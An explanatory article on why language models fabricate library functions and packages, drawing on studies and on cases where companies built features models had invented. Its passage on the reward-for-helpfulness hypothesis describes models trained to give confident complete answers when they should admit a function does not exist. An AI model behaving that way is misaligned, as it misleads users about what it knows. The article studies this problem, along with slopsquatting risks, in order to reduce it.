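# Why fabricated API functions tend to be the ones developers wish existed

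## What a fabricated function is and how it could come about

Code written by large language models relies on libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions that a program can call by name. A fabricated function is a function, method or parameter that a model's code uses as part of a real library but that the library does not contain. Researchers class this as a type of hallucination. Fabricated functions often look like something the library ought to have. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of `np.linear_regression(X, y)`, a call to NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays. NumPy has no such function, but fitting a line to data is a very common task, and many people would use the function if it existed.

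Cases like this led to the idea that models tend to fabricate the functions developers wish existed. The idea combines several claims, and more than one mechanism could produce the pattern.

### Functions, packages and registries

A function is a named piece of code that does one job when a program calls it. For example, `load_image("cat.png")` reads a picture from a file. A method is a function that belongs to an object, and a parameter is a named setting that the caller passes in. Authors usually distribute a library as a package, which a developer installs with a command such as `pip install numpy`. The command downloads the package from a registry, a public store where each package has a unique name. Python's registry is PyPI, JavaScript's is npm and Rust's is crates.io.

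A Python library can have two names. *Distribution package vs. import package*, in the Python Packaging User Guide, distinguishes the name used to install a library from the name written after `import` in code. The two usually match by convention, but PyPI does not enforce this. The image library Pillow is installed as `Pillow` but imported as `PIL`, because it began as a continuation of an older library, PIL, and kept the old import name so that people could switch easily.

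This makes fabricated packages (names that a model imports or tells the user to install, though the registry has no such package) easy to overcount. Looking up every imported name on PyPI will wrongly flag packages that programmers use every day as missing. In *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025), most of the names that failed to resolve were aliases such as `cv2` and `yaml`, which belong to well-known libraries. *Is ChatGPT a Good Software Librarian?* (2024) traced 730 library mentions that failed to import or install, all from ChatGPT's answers to questions on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. The user's question had named the library in 241 of them, another 223 were aliases, and seven were genuine mistakes. Those numbers describe an old model, but fabricated packages are still easy to overcount.

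Fabricated functions and packages also fail differently. A call to a fabricated function produces an error when the program reaches it, whereas a fabricated package produces an error only until someone registers its name, which gives attackers a reason to register it (slopsquatting). A result about packages therefore does not necessarily hold for functions.

### How a model writes a name

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software then picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model therefore generates a name like `save_audio` one token at a time, perhaps `save`, then `_`, then `audio`.

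Suppose a user of an imaginary library called `media` asks for a program that loads a recording, makes it louder and saves it. After writing `media.save_`, the model might give `audio` a probability of 0.6 and `image` 0.2, with the rest spread thinly (the figures are invented). `audio` is a natural continuation because the request concerns a recording and `load_audio` appears a few lines earlier. Whether `save_audio` exists affects the prediction only indirectly, through whatever the model learned about `media` in training. By this point it is also late for the model to abstain, which means saying that the function does not exist instead of writing code. It would have had to do so earlier, because in the text it learned from, a half-written function call is rarely followed by a statement that the library cannot save audio.

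Nothing in this loop checks whether the name exists in the library. Engineers can add such a check. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tests one that turns the documentation of Python libraries into a formal grammar and rules out any token that would break it. The check raised the average response time from 22 seconds to about 35. On one of three problem sets, all three small models tested produced fewer errors of the kind that fabrications cause. On the other two, the rate fell for some models and rose for others. The check also can't show the model which of the permitted names is right. In one example, it removed an invalid parameter, and the model then wrote a call with valid parameters that still gave the wrong plot.

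Coding agents can correct a fabricated function after running their code or opening documentation. But Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) point out in *LibEvoBench* that an agent writes hundreds of calls per file in a single pass, and looks something up only when it recognizes a gap in its knowledge. If the model produces a wrong name with high probability, the agent may not notice the gap until the code runs.

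### Fabrications and ordinary bugs

A fabricated function misstates what a library contains, which other coding errors need not do. A program that sorts a list in the wrong direction has a bug, but every function in it may be real. A missing bracket only breaks the rules of the language, and Miranda-Pena and colleagues compare it to a grammatical mistake in prose. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, makes the same distinction from the user's side. Running the code exposes an invented method immediately, while other mistakes can go unnoticed.

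It isn't always clear whether a function is fabricated. *Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) counts any symbol missing from the official documentation as a hallucination, and distinguishes this from misuse, where the model picks a real but unsuitable name. In the paper's main example, a model updating old Android code writes the constant `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which exists nowhere in Android. It also calls `setStreamType` on an object that has no such method, though another Android class does. The paper counts both as hallucinations, but the second looks more like a real method recalled with the wrong class than an invention.

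Reported rates depend heavily on what researchers count as a fabrication. Miranda-Pena and colleagues report that models used non-existent library features in 8.1–40% of responses. That range comes from small models and older ones such as GPT-4. It also includes type errors, where the function may be real but the data passed to it is of the wrong kind, so the 40% is not a rate of fabricated functions. When they inspected samples by hand, they attributed more than 30% of the apparent hallucinations on two of their three benchmarks to unclear tasks.

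### Plausible, convenient or requested

"The functions developers wish existed" can mean at least three things.

A fabricated name is *plausible* if it follows the conventions of the library or the language. One test is whether its parts appear in real names elsewhere in the library. The invented name `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM` passes because Android has a real constant called `CONTENT_TYPE_MUSIC`, but it seems unlikely that any developer would wish for it.

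A name is *convenient* if the function would do the user's task in one call where the real library needs several. The test is how much longer the shortest working code is than the invented call. `np.linear_regression` is convenient but rather less plausible, because NumPy's own least-squares routine has the terse name `linalg.lstsq` and the invented name sounds more like scikit-learn, a machine-learning library.

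A name is *requested* if developers asked for that function, on a forum or in the project's public list of issues, before the model generated the name. This is the strictest reading and the closest to an actual wish. The prompt that triggered the fabrication doesn't count as a request, because nearly every coding prompt asks for something and nearly every fabricated name would then qualify.

### Candidate explanations

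The simplest explanation is interpolation, in which the model extends patterns in names it has seen. Miranda-Pena and colleagues quote a call that gives scikit-learn's `CountVectorizer`, a tool for counting words, a parameter called `punctuation_pattern`. That parameter doesn't exist, but the tool has a real one called `token_pattern`. If interpolation is the main cause, fabricated names should mostly recombine parts of real names, even where the result is of no use to anyone.

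Some support comes from *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark in which models write tests for existing software projects. In Go projects, showing the model more of the surrounding code cut invented packages from 23.2% to 3.9% of the failures classed as API hallucination, while calls to non-existent functions in real packages rose from 71.2% to 85.9%. *XREPOTEST* attributes this to models overgeneralizing and inventing plausible methods for types that do exist. That may be right, but these figures are shares of a total, so the share of invented functions would have risen to about 89% if invented packages had declined and every other count had stayed the same. The figures do show that, in Go, context helped much more with package names than with function names.

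A second possibility is that the model took the name from its training text, which contains proposals for functions that nobody built, private helper functions from people's own projects, and code for other versions of a library. For example, the invalid parameter that the grammar check removed was `use_line_collection`, in a call to the plotting library Matplotlib. Miranda-Pena and colleagues call it imaginary, but it existed in earlier versions of Matplotlib. Matplotlib's *API Changes for 3.3.0* records that `use_line_collection=True` became the default, and its *API Changes for 3.8.0* lists the option's `False` setting among the removals.

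Cipollone and colleagues measured how often models give names from the wrong version of a library, using a record of which names existed in each of 29 versions of three Python libraries. In one task they gave models a description of a function and asked for its name, without tools or extended reasoning. For functions that had changed between versions, GPT-5.5 gave a name from the wrong version in 0.1–0.5% of answers, depending on the library, and a name found in no version in 1.5–6.7%. Old versions therefore explain few of its wrong function names in that task. When the model had to list a function's parameters from memory, though, around half of the wrong ones for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, had been valid in some other version, as had about a fifth for the scientific library SciPy. Newer models also fabricate much less often. For PyTorch, names found in no version fell from 38.5%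 of answers with GPT-5 to 6.7% with GPT-5.5.

For packages, the training-text account looks stronger. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) searched large training corpora for package names that older models had fabricated, and often found them word for word. Some of those names may belong to real libraries, because the paper checked imports against PyPI, where a library can be listed under a different name from the one used to import it. If training text is the main source, fabricated names should appear in documents older than the model. This account also explains most directly how a model could fabricate a function that developers had requested: somebody proposed the function, the proposal went into the training data, and the model repeated it.

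Fabricated names can come from the prompt as well as from the training text. A user describes what they want, and the model turns the description into an identifier. *Is ChatGPT a Good Software Librarian?* lists a question about "fuzzy" hashtables that produced `import fuzzyhashmap`, and one about using ptiPython with Flask-Script that produced `import flask_ptipython`. (Extensions of the web framework Flask often have names beginning with `flask_`, so interpolation could also explain that name.) The user can even supply the whole name. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models responded to a request to use the non-existent npm package `dotenv-vault-lite` as if the package existed. If fabricated names come from the prompt, they should change when the user words the same request differently.

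None of this explains why the model writes a call when it could abstain. The hypothesis of reward for apparent helpfulness attributes this to post-training, the stage after initial training on text and code, in which developers adjust the model with human ratings, example answers or automatic checks. If that stage scores a confident, complete answer above an admission that the function does not exist, the model learns to answer. This can happen even if nobody prefers wrong answers, because a guess that is sometimes right scores better on average than an admission that always scores zero. But models also fabricate before post-training, because they have only learned to continue text with likely words. Reward can therefore explain why fabrication survives or grows during post-training, but not where it starts. If the hypothesis is right, models should abstain more once the scoring gives credit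 for abstaining.

Models also fail to abstain outside of code. Ravichander and colleagues included tasks where the right response was to decline, such as describing a meeting between two people whose lives never overlapped, and even the best of the 14 models they tested answered 29% of the time. This is consistent with the reward hypothesis but doesn't test it, because the researchers did not vary how the models were trained.

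Finally, the pattern may partly reflect which fabrications people notice and report. Willison describes invented methods as a surprisingly common complaint among developers who try these models. A developer who loses ten minutes to a function that would have been perfect is likely to tell others about it, while one who hits a mundane fabrication like `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM` fixes the line and forgets it. If this selective noticing explains much of the pattern, a complete log of fabrications should contain a much smaller share of functions developers wish existed than the anecdotes do.

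### A library with three gaps

Let the imaginary `media` library build its function names from three verbs and four nouns. Nine of the twelve combinations exist.

| | image | audio | video | text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **load** | `load_image` | `load_audio` | `load_video` | missing |
| **save** | `save_image` | missing | `save_video` | `save_text` |
| **convert** | `convert_image` | `convert_audio` | missing | `convert_text` |

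Suppose a very crude model has learned that names in `media` consist of a verb, an underscore and a noun, but has no information about which of the twelve exist. Given a task, it writes the matching verb and noun. If users ask for all twelve jobs equally often, its code works three times in four. The rest of the time it writes `load_text`, `save_audio` or `convert_video`. Each name is plausible because it follows the pattern, and the function would be convenient because the user has just asked for that job. Someone may well have already filed a feature request for it.

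So every function this model fabricates looks like one a developer wished for, although nothing in the model favours such functions. This is a selection effect. When the same procedure produces one of the nine real functions, the code runs and nobody calls it a fabrication. That leaves only the missing functions, and a missing function that users run into is more or less by definition one they want.

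The bare observation of `save_audio` is therefore nearly worthless as evidence about causes. Interpolation predicts it from `load_audio` and `save_image`. The user's own words contain "save" and a recording. Some project on the internet surely has a private helper function with that name. A rater would like the look of the finished program, and the developer will remember it. To tell the explanations apart one needs cases where they disagree:

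| Explanation | What it predicts for `media` | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | `save_audio`, even if the user says "write my recording to disk" | Names that ignore the library's verbs and nouns |
| Prompt as a wish | `write_recording` for that same request | The same name however the user words it |
| Training text | `save_audio` appears in code or proposals older than the model | Frequent fabrications that appear in no earlier text |
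| Reward for apparent helpfulness | More abstention once scoring gives credit for it | No change in abstention |
| Selective noticing | A full log with many names of no use to anyone | A full log as wish-like as the anecdotes |

Real cases will be less clear-cut than the table. If a user wants to use `media` to remove the hiss from a recording, no verb in the library fits, and a fabricated `remove_noise` would have little basis in the library's own names. It could still follow the conventions of other audio libraries, and if the model can draw on enough of them, interpolation becomes hard to refute.

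Interpolation and reward can also both contribute to the same fabrication. The chance that the model fabricates `save_audio` is the chance that it writes a call at all, multiplied by the chance that such a call is `save_audio`. Reward mainly affects the first factor, and interpolation the second. If the model writes a call 90% of the time and picks `save_audio` in 60% of those cases, it fabricates `save_audio` 54% of the time. If new training makes it abstain more, so that it writes a call only 30% of the time, the rate drops to 18%, but `save_audio` is still the name it invents most often.

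## Instant and Soundslice: products that built what a model had made up

A real counterpart to `save_audio` comes from Instant, a company whose database lets developers build apps without running their own server. Programs change the data by calling methods on an object named `tx`, short for transaction. Originally, `tx.update` changed a record if it existed and created one if it didn't. Language models kept writing `tx.create` for new records, although Instant had no such method.

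In an early version of its guide for models, Instant listed `create` among the common mistakes, noted that the method didn't exist, and asked models not to hallucinate other APIs (the functions and names that a library or service offers to other programs). It later added the method. Niki Tonsky reported the change in *Gaslight-driven development* in July 2025, and Instant's product page now lists `create` first among the calls for changing data. `tx.create` gives an error if a record with the same ID already exists, whereas the older `tx.update` would change that record.

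Niki, a programmer who contributed to Instant, thinks the models wrote `tx.create` because they had seen a vast number of other APIs and proposed the most obvious name, the one every developer would also think of first. There was also a pattern in Instant itself, whose permission rules already used `create` for the right to add records.

So `tx.create` is clearly plausible. It is hardly more convenient, because `tx.update` already did the job in one call. Niki mentions no developer who had asked for it, but he explains why such requests might be rare. Developers who get an API wrong tend to blame themselves, read the documentation and fix their code, so the company may never learn that they had a problem. The lack of known requests is therefore weak evidence that nobody wanted the function.

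Niki acknowledges that models won't guess an interface that does something new, because they haven't learned from anything similar. He doubts that many developers are building one, and suggests that most would do better with the obvious design anyway.

His title is a half-joking name for the whole practice. Gaslighting people means making them doubt their own memory, and models call missing functions as if they had always existed. Instant had a commercial reason to build what models had made up. When the team announced in 2026 that it was joining OpenAI and would close its cloud service, it said that most users had come to work through agents. If agents write most of your customers' code, a name that agents guess correctly is worth having whether or not any human wished for it.

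### Guitar tablature at Soundslice

The better-known case is Soundslice, a website where musicians edit and play back sheet music. Its scanner turns photographs of printed music into notation. ChatGPT made up a product feature for people to use on the site, rather than an API function.

Holovaty (2025), one of Soundslice's developers, describes in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* how he discovered the invented feature. He reads the scanner's error logs to see which images give poor results, and he began to notice screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing ASCII tablature. Soundslice could not read this tablature, a rough way of writing guitar music with ordinary keyboard characters. He was puzzled for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself and it told him to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature to hear it played.

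According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*, Soundslice had never advertised an importer for ASCII tablature, so ChatGPT was probably not repeating old marketing. PC Gamer's *Gaslight-driven development* quotes Holovaty telling 404 Media that 5–10 of these images arrived each day for a month or two, which would be between 150 and 600 in total. He could ignore them, put up a banner saying that ChatGPT was wrong, or spend a few hours building the feature. He built it, though it had been near the bottom of the list of software he expected to write that year.

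The feature ChatGPT invented was close to what Soundslice already offered. In a thread on the forum Hacker News, also titled *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty explained that Soundslice had supported tablature for more than ten years, with an editor and importers for several other formats. Like `save_audio`, ASCII import was missing from a nearly complete set. ASCII also suited ChatGPT, which could write tablature as text. One commenter thought the new feature felt like an artifact of ChatGPT's limitations.

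Holovaty writes that the company decided to "meet the market demand", but he has mixed feelings about it and asks whether anyone should develop features in response to misinformation. The uploads are limited evidence of demand, because the people sending screenshots had just received tablature from ChatGPT, along with the advice to take it to Soundslice. Their uploads show that people will try a feature once they are told it exists, but not that anyone wanted to import ASCII tablature beforehand. Holovaty had only begun to notice such images in the preceding few months, so there may have been few earlier attempts.

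### Later cases

Tessl, which makes tools for coding agents, offers better evidence that a feature was wanted before a model made it up. Oza (2026), in *How we turned AI hallucination into a product feature*, describes searching Google for how to install the company's own product. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, gave two methods. One correctly used npm. The other used `curl`, a program that downloads files, to fetch an installer script and run it. Tessl did not officially support the `curl` method at the time, but added support within a day.

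Tessl did have the idea before the model made its mistake. An installer of this kind was already on its roadmap in rough form, and one of Oza's colleagues noted that an unsupported version was live. Oza gives the same explanation as Niki, attributing the model's invention to the fact that most modern command-line tools offer such an installer. But there is no customer in the story, because Oza found the error in a dry run before a launch. The feature Tessl made real was an installation command, again not a function.

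SageOx has made the practice routine. Coding agents use its command-line tool, which records failed commands and responds with "did you mean?" suggestions, according to SageOx's documentation. In *The Hive is Buzzing*, Banerjee says a dashboard of agents' failed attempts guided what the company built next, including a search over a team's shared context and later one over its code.

### Designing an interface from a model's guesses

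Some developers now deliberately prompt models to make up API functions. In the Hacker News thread, a programmer posting as kragen describes giving GPT-4 some example code and a feature to add without telling it how the API works, so the model has to guess. Sometimes the guess is better than what kragen had in mind, and kragen then changes the API so that the model's code runs. Developers can also test an existing API by showing the model code that uses it and asking what the code does. A wrong answer suggests that the API is confusing.

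According to Kragen, adopting a model's guesses only makes an interface's names easier to guess. It doesn't help if the interface is inefficient, unreliable or hard to combine with other code. The method also fails for very popular APIs, presumably because the model already produces their real names instead of guessing.

Another commenter had written an image library at work with a function called `image_get()`. When asked for scripts with little more context than `import mylib`, ChatGPT almost always called `mylib.imread()` instead. The name `imread` comes from Matlab, a language for numerical computing, and several Python image libraries use it. Nothing in `mylib` could have suggested it. For an anecdote, this is clear evidence of interpolation from other libraries. But `imread` hardly counts as a function developers wished for, because `mylib` could already read images, and at least two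 people in the thread thought `image_get` was the clearer name. Kragen replied that `imread` is clearer to anyone who has used the libraries that share it, though it would mislead people if the function behaved differently from theirs. Someone else would add `imread` as an undocumented second name.

The same choice comes up whenever agents use a tool in a way its makers didn't intend. One developer in the thread found that changing a tool to match what the model tried worked much better than writing documentation to correct the model. mabl's *Why I've started channeling agent defaults instead of fighting them* (2026) similarly recommends finding out what an agent is already inclined to do and shaping the system around it.

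Freestyle, a company that rents out virtual machines, disagrees in its July 2026 post *Designing APIs for Agents*, which argues against accepting calls that are nearly right. If an API takes several spellings of the same thing, agents will use all of them in different parts of a program, and whoever reviews the code later has to work out whether they mean the same. Freestyle would rather return a precise error, since agents can now read the documentation and correct themselves. It still wants field names that models will interpret correctly, such as `displayName` instead of a vague `name`. Both camps study what models guess, but Freestyle uses wrong guesses to find ambiguous names and doesn't try to make the guesses work.

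Freestyle has the stronger case where the model's invented name would only duplicate an existing one, as `imread` would. `tx.create` is harder to object to because it won't modify an existing record, so seeing it in code gives the reader information that `tx.update` does not.

### Which fabrications get a blog post

All of these stories come from people who built the invented feature or at least considered it. A company that adds a feature because a chatbot made it up gets an entertaining story and some free publicity, but it has nothing to announce when the fabrication is useless.

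Instant has examples of both kinds. The early guide that warned against `create` also warned against `newData.ref`, which did not exist either. Instant did have `data.ref`, `auth.ref` and an object called `newData`, so the invented name fills a gap in a pattern, as `save_audio` does. A guide for agents on skills.sh states that Instant's filters have no `$exists`, `$nin` or `$regex`. It gives no reason for singling out those three, but they are standard operators in MongoDB, a widely used database, and the most likely reason is that models kept writing them.

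Some made-up functions would be odd to build. Unblocked, which sells developer tools, cites a January 2026 report in which Claude wrote file-upload code around a method called `prisma.$upload`. Prisma is a library for working with databases, and several of its real methods start with a dollar sign. The developer would no doubt have liked the call to work, but Prisma isn't meant for storing uploaded files.

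These features were also easy to build. The importer took Soundslice a few hours, Tessl had its installer half finished, and `tx.create` needed little beyond what `tx.update` already did. If ChatGPT had invented a Soundslice feature that separates a recording of an orchestra into individual parts, the company would probably have shown the same number of confused users a banner instead. Companies' choices therefore reflect how easy a feature is to build, how many people the model has misled, and how much anyone wanted the feature.

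A complete log, like one SageOx's tool could keep, would include the useless fabrications too, but it wouldn't show whether developers wanted the same things before a model made them up.

### A test against feature requests

Researchers could find that out by comparing fabricated functions with what developers had publicly requested, but no study seems to have done so. Work such as *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) instead measures how often models fabricate functions and tries to reduce the rate.

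The study would start with libraries that have dated releases and public issue trackers, where users report bugs and request features. For each library, researchers would list functions that it lacks but that would fit its naming conventions, like the three gaps in `media`. They would write one prompt per missing function, describing the task without naming the function, and run a model on every prompt without documentation. The names that appear in the model's code would form the fabricated group, and the rest would be the controls. This method would miss inventions that don't follow the library's conventions, such as `imread`, but it would give every listed name the same chance to appear.

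The names in the two groups must be equally plausible and describe equally common tasks. Otherwise the study would only confirm that models and people both produce natural names for common tasks. Developers who know the library could rate each name's plausibility without knowing which group it belongs to. The model's probabilities can't be used for matching, because names with equal probabilities would appear about equally often, leaving few controls. Other raters, who also don't know the groups, would then search the issue trackers for requests that match what each function does, since users rarely propose the exact name.

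Dates matter most. A request from before the model's training text ends could have been part of that text. A request from after the model's release could come from a user whom the model had misled, as at Soundslice. Only between those two dates can a request be neither, and even then an older model might have prompted it. That window is usually short, so the study needs a lot of names. Suppose it has 2,000 in each group and finds the following (all numbers are invented):

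| When developers first asked for the function | Fabricated names | Control names |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training text ends | 240 | 100 |
| Between then and the model's release | 42 | 40 |
| After the release | 150 | 50 |

Developers had already requested 240 of the fabricated functions, but they had also requested 100 of the controls, so the excess is 140, or 7% of the fabricated names. In the middle row the excess nearly disappears. This model would have no particular ability to come up with functions that developers wanted but had not yet asked for in writing, and the excess in the first row would most likely come from text it had read. If the middle row were 90 against 40, the fabricated names would match later requests more often than the controls did, which would be the best evidence yet that models invent what developers want.

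Adding up the rows gives 432 fabricated functions that match a request, against 190 controls. The total includes requests that the model itself may have caused, so the gap may overstate how well the model predicted requests. Even with those included, 1,568 of the 2,000 fabricated functions, or 78%, would match no request, though fabricated functions would be more than twice as likely as the controls to match one.

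Researchers could run the same comparison on later releases, counting how many names from each group the library added. They would also have to read the maintainers' reasons for adding them. Otherwise, `tx.create` would count as a successful prediction, even though Instant added it because models kept writing it.

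## Made-up methods in real libraries: Android, cloud services and private code

Most fabrications turn up in routine work, such as updating old Android code, and never lead to a new feature. Android apps used to set the type of sound they were playing with one call, `setAudioStreamType`, which takes a number. The preferred method is now `setAudioAttributes`, which takes an object describing the sound. The app has to create that object first, using a helper called a builder. In the main example from Tileria and colleagues, the prompt names the new method, but the model creates the object incorrectly by calling `setStreamType`, a method the builder doesn't have.

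The paper traces `setStreamType` to an older class, `AudioManager`, so it counts the method as a misplaced member, meaning a real method on the wrong object. An invented member is a method that no class has.

A misplaced member suggests faulty recall, because the name was in the training text, probably near code similar to what the model is now rewriting. An invented member can't come from the library's own code, so the model must have built it from parts of other names or from words in the prompt, or copied it from another project.

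The line between the two isn't always clear. Android's builder does have a method called `setLegacyStreamType`, which accepts the old number. The model may have moved `setStreamType` from another class, or it may have dropped a word from the right name. Either way, the builder already had a method that did what the made-up one was supposed to do.

Tileria and colleagues gave 51 such updates to two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Codestral-22B. Qwen2.5 got 32 wrong, 26 of them with at least one fabrication. Codestral got 36 wrong, 21 of them with at least one fabrication. Qwen2.5's fabrications included 15 constants, imports and other stand-alone names, and 28 methods that the object did not have. Codestral's included 12 stand-alone names and 25 methods. The researchers conclude that models are more prone to linking valid names to the wrong types. That may be right, but their method counts include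 invented members as well as misplaced ones, and they don't count the two separately. They also favoured updates that require new objects over simple renames, which probably gave the models more chances to get a method wrong than a constant.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the names were plausible. When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini to find the fabrications, it missed eight in each model's output and raised 18 false alarms in total. A program that looked up each name in Android's documentation raised no false alarms and found 73% of Qwen2.5's fabrications and 90% of Codestral's.

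### Fabricated, or real but wrong

Two other studies do separate fabricated functions from real functions that don't fit the task. In *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025) hid one method name at a time in Python and Java files from GitHub and asked StarCoder-7B and the 2024 version of GitHub Copilot to fill it in. They then sorted by hand a sample of the answers that differed from the original. Depending on the model and language, they labelled 29–41% as fabricated, 22–30% as real methods that did the wrong thing and 17–27% as acceptable alternatives.

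The fabricated share may be somewhat too high because the category may include some real methods. In one example, the model called `setCubic` on an object, and the next line calls `setQuintic` on the same object. The paper describes `setCubic` as "non-existent or irrelevant", so it may be a real method, although it looks like a clear case of interpolation.

Cipollone and colleagues, who tested models up to GPT-5.5, found that most wrong function names were real functions from the same library rather than fabrications. Both kinds of error became rarer with each generation of GPT models, but fabrications declined faster. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with Copilot, but real names probably make up a growing share of the remaining errors. When the newer models fail, they tend to use common functions that exist in most versions of the library. These mistakes are harder to notice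 than fabrications because the code often runs.

### Why rare functions are harder

Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, measured how much a function's rarity matters. Their benchmark, CloudAPIBench, has 622 short Python tasks for AWS and Azure, the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft. Each task contains a few lines of code and a comment describing the next step, and stops just before the API call.

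To estimate how familiar each function would be, the researchers counted how often its name occurs in the relevant files of The Stack v2, a very large collection of public code. Functions with up to 10 occurrences count as rare, those with 11–100 as medium and the rest as common. A model's call is valid if it names a suitable function and its arguments fit.

GPT-4o wrote valid calls for 94% of common functions, 79% of medium ones and 39% of rare ones. The drop was steeper for smaller models. Google's CodeGemma-7B wrote valid calls for 88% of common functions but 12% of rare ones.

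Some invalid calls use real functions. In 53% of its failures on rare functions, GPT-4o named a function that doesn't exist. In another 34% it used the right function with the wrong arguments, and in the remaining 13% it used a real but unsuitable function. Since 61% of its attempts at rare functions failed, GPT-4o fabricated a function in about a third of all those attempts. CodeGemma-7B did so in nearly half. Current models would do much better, but there is little reason to think rarity no longer matters.

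This fits interpolation well. A model can reproduce a name it has seen hundreds of times but has to construct one it has hardly seen, and the constructed name is sometimes right. Cloud libraries name their functions quite regularly (`add_user_to_group`, `get_network_resources`), so some of GPT-4o's valid calls to rare functions may have been good guesses, although it may also have seen the names in documentation. As with the imaginary `media` library, people call a guess a fabrication only when it is wrong.

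Rarity may not explain the whole gap, though. Jain and colleagues chose groups of functions with a similar mix of required arguments but did not match the groups on how guessable the names were. Rare functions may do more specialized jobs and have longer, odder names.

One of their examples shows that the words in a fabricated name can come from the prompt. The comment in the prompt was "Get latest upgrade details for compose deployment", and CodeGemma-7B wrote `get_latest_upgrade_details`. The real function is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. The invented name repeats the first four words of the comment in order and takes at most its lower-case letters and underscores from the library's conventions.

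### Documentation helps if it is the right page

The obvious remedy is to show the model the documentation. Jain and colleagues had the model write a call, used that call to search for the documentation of a similar function, added what they found to the prompt and let the model try again. Search engines make mistakes, so they set theirs to return the right function only half the time. GPT-4o's share of valid calls changed as follows:

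| | Rare functions | Medium | Common functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 38.6% | 78.7% | 93.7% |
| Documentation for every call | 47.9% | 53.3% | 54.6% |
| Documentation only when in doubt | 55.4% | 82.0% | 94.2% |

With documentation for every call, GPT-4o got better at rare functions and much worse at common ones. All three results ended up close to 50%, which is how often the prompt contained the right page. GPT-4o seems to have used whatever function the page described, even when it would otherwise have written the correct call from memory.

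Documentation helped when the search returned the right page. With a search that always found the correct function, the small model StarCoder2-3B went from 42% valid calls to 89% across all tasks. Giving it only the function's name raised the rate to just 53%, while giving it the name and a list of arguments raised it to 87%. So even a model that is given the right name can easily get the rest of the call wrong.

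For the last row of the table, the researchers added documentation only if the model's first attempt named a function that doesn't exist, or if the model gave any part of the name a probability below 0.8. Under this rule, GPT-4o received documentation for 51% of rare functions but only 3% of common ones. Calls with low-probability names were more often invalid, so the probabilities can serve as a warning, though ordinary code generation doesn't use them that way.

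Models can still get a function wrong when the prompt includes the right documentation. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested small or fairly old models, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, on 270 changes to popular Python libraries that came out after the models' training data. They told the models about each change and asked for an example that used the updated function. Among the programs where the model tried to use the update, 66% ran when the prompt included full documentation, compared with 43% when it only contained a short description of the change. In the other programs, the models mostly left the function out, used the old one or made one up.

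### Private code

Functions in a company's private code are the extreme case of rarity, because a public model has never seen them. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* tested models on 200 snippets from an internal Huawei project, half calling functions from outside libraries and half calling the project's own. On average, the models hallucinated in 12.75% of calls to outside libraries and 85.25% of calls to the project's own functions.

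The four models were small and are now old: CodeLlama with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 and 6.7 billion. The paper also counts misused functions and wrong arguments as hallucinations, so the rate of fabricated functions alone may be lower. Still, a high rate is unsurprising, because a programmer who had to complete calls into a project without looking at it would also get most of them wrong.

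In an example from a public Java project, a program needs to check whether a character in a simulation will react to something. The correct call is `reaction.willReact()`, but CodeLlama-7B wrote `reaction.getReact()`. The class has a method called `setReact`, and Java programmers usually pair a `set` method with a `get` method, so the invented name is arguably more conventional than the real one. Adding `getReact` would still be useless, because `willReact` already provides the same information.

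When the researchers listed the valid functions in the prompt, the average hallucination rate for the project's own functions fell from 85% to 44%. Their own system, MARIN, adds an outline of the related files to the prompt and, while the model writes a function name, rules out any token that can't lead to a valid one. On recent public Java projects, MARIN reduced the share of calls with a hallucination by 74% compared with a method that only retrieved similar code.

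Like the grammar check from Miranda-Pena and colleagues, the restriction can't determine which valid name is the right one. In the `willReact` example it would still allow `getCurrentActivity`, so the model has to rely on the outline in the prompt to choose correctly.

### Using the fabricated name to find the real one

Eghbali and Pradel (2024), in *De-Hallucinator*, treat a fabricated name as a clue. Suppose a developer is writing a function that returns the documents most relevant to a keyword. The project already has a function that measures relevance, but it is in another file that the model can't see. De-Hallucinator works like this:

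1. It lists all the functions, classes and attributes in the project, and turns each into a vector (a list of numbers) so that similar pieces of code get similar vectors.
2. The model completes the code. It sorts the documents by `x.score`, which doesn't exist.
3. De-Hallucinator turns each line of this attempt into a vector too, and looks for the closest entries in its list. One of them is `relevance(document, keyword)`.
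4. It adds the closest entries to the prompt as comments, and the model tries again. This time the model sorts the documents by `relevance`.

If necessary, De-Hallucinator repeats the last two steps with the new attempt. In the published example, the second attempt passes the keyword before the document, the reverse of their order in the function's definition. Both are text, so Python wouldn't raise an error, and the paper marks the answer as correct.

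De-Hallucinator's success rate gives a rough idea of how closely made-up functions resemble real ones. Eghbali and Pradel tested four models on Python code with a call to one of the project's own functions removed. They kept only tasks where the model's first answer didn't match the original. De-Hallucinator raised the share of calls that matched exactly from 5–8% to 6–13%, depending on the model.

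The search usually didn't find the right function. The researchers checked 20 tasks per model by hand, in which each model had missed or misused between 15 and 18 functions. The right one made it into the prompt only three to six times, even though De-Hallucinator added as many as 20 candidates. They say the first attempt usually had little in common with the correct code, which would mean that most of these errors weren't close to the right function.

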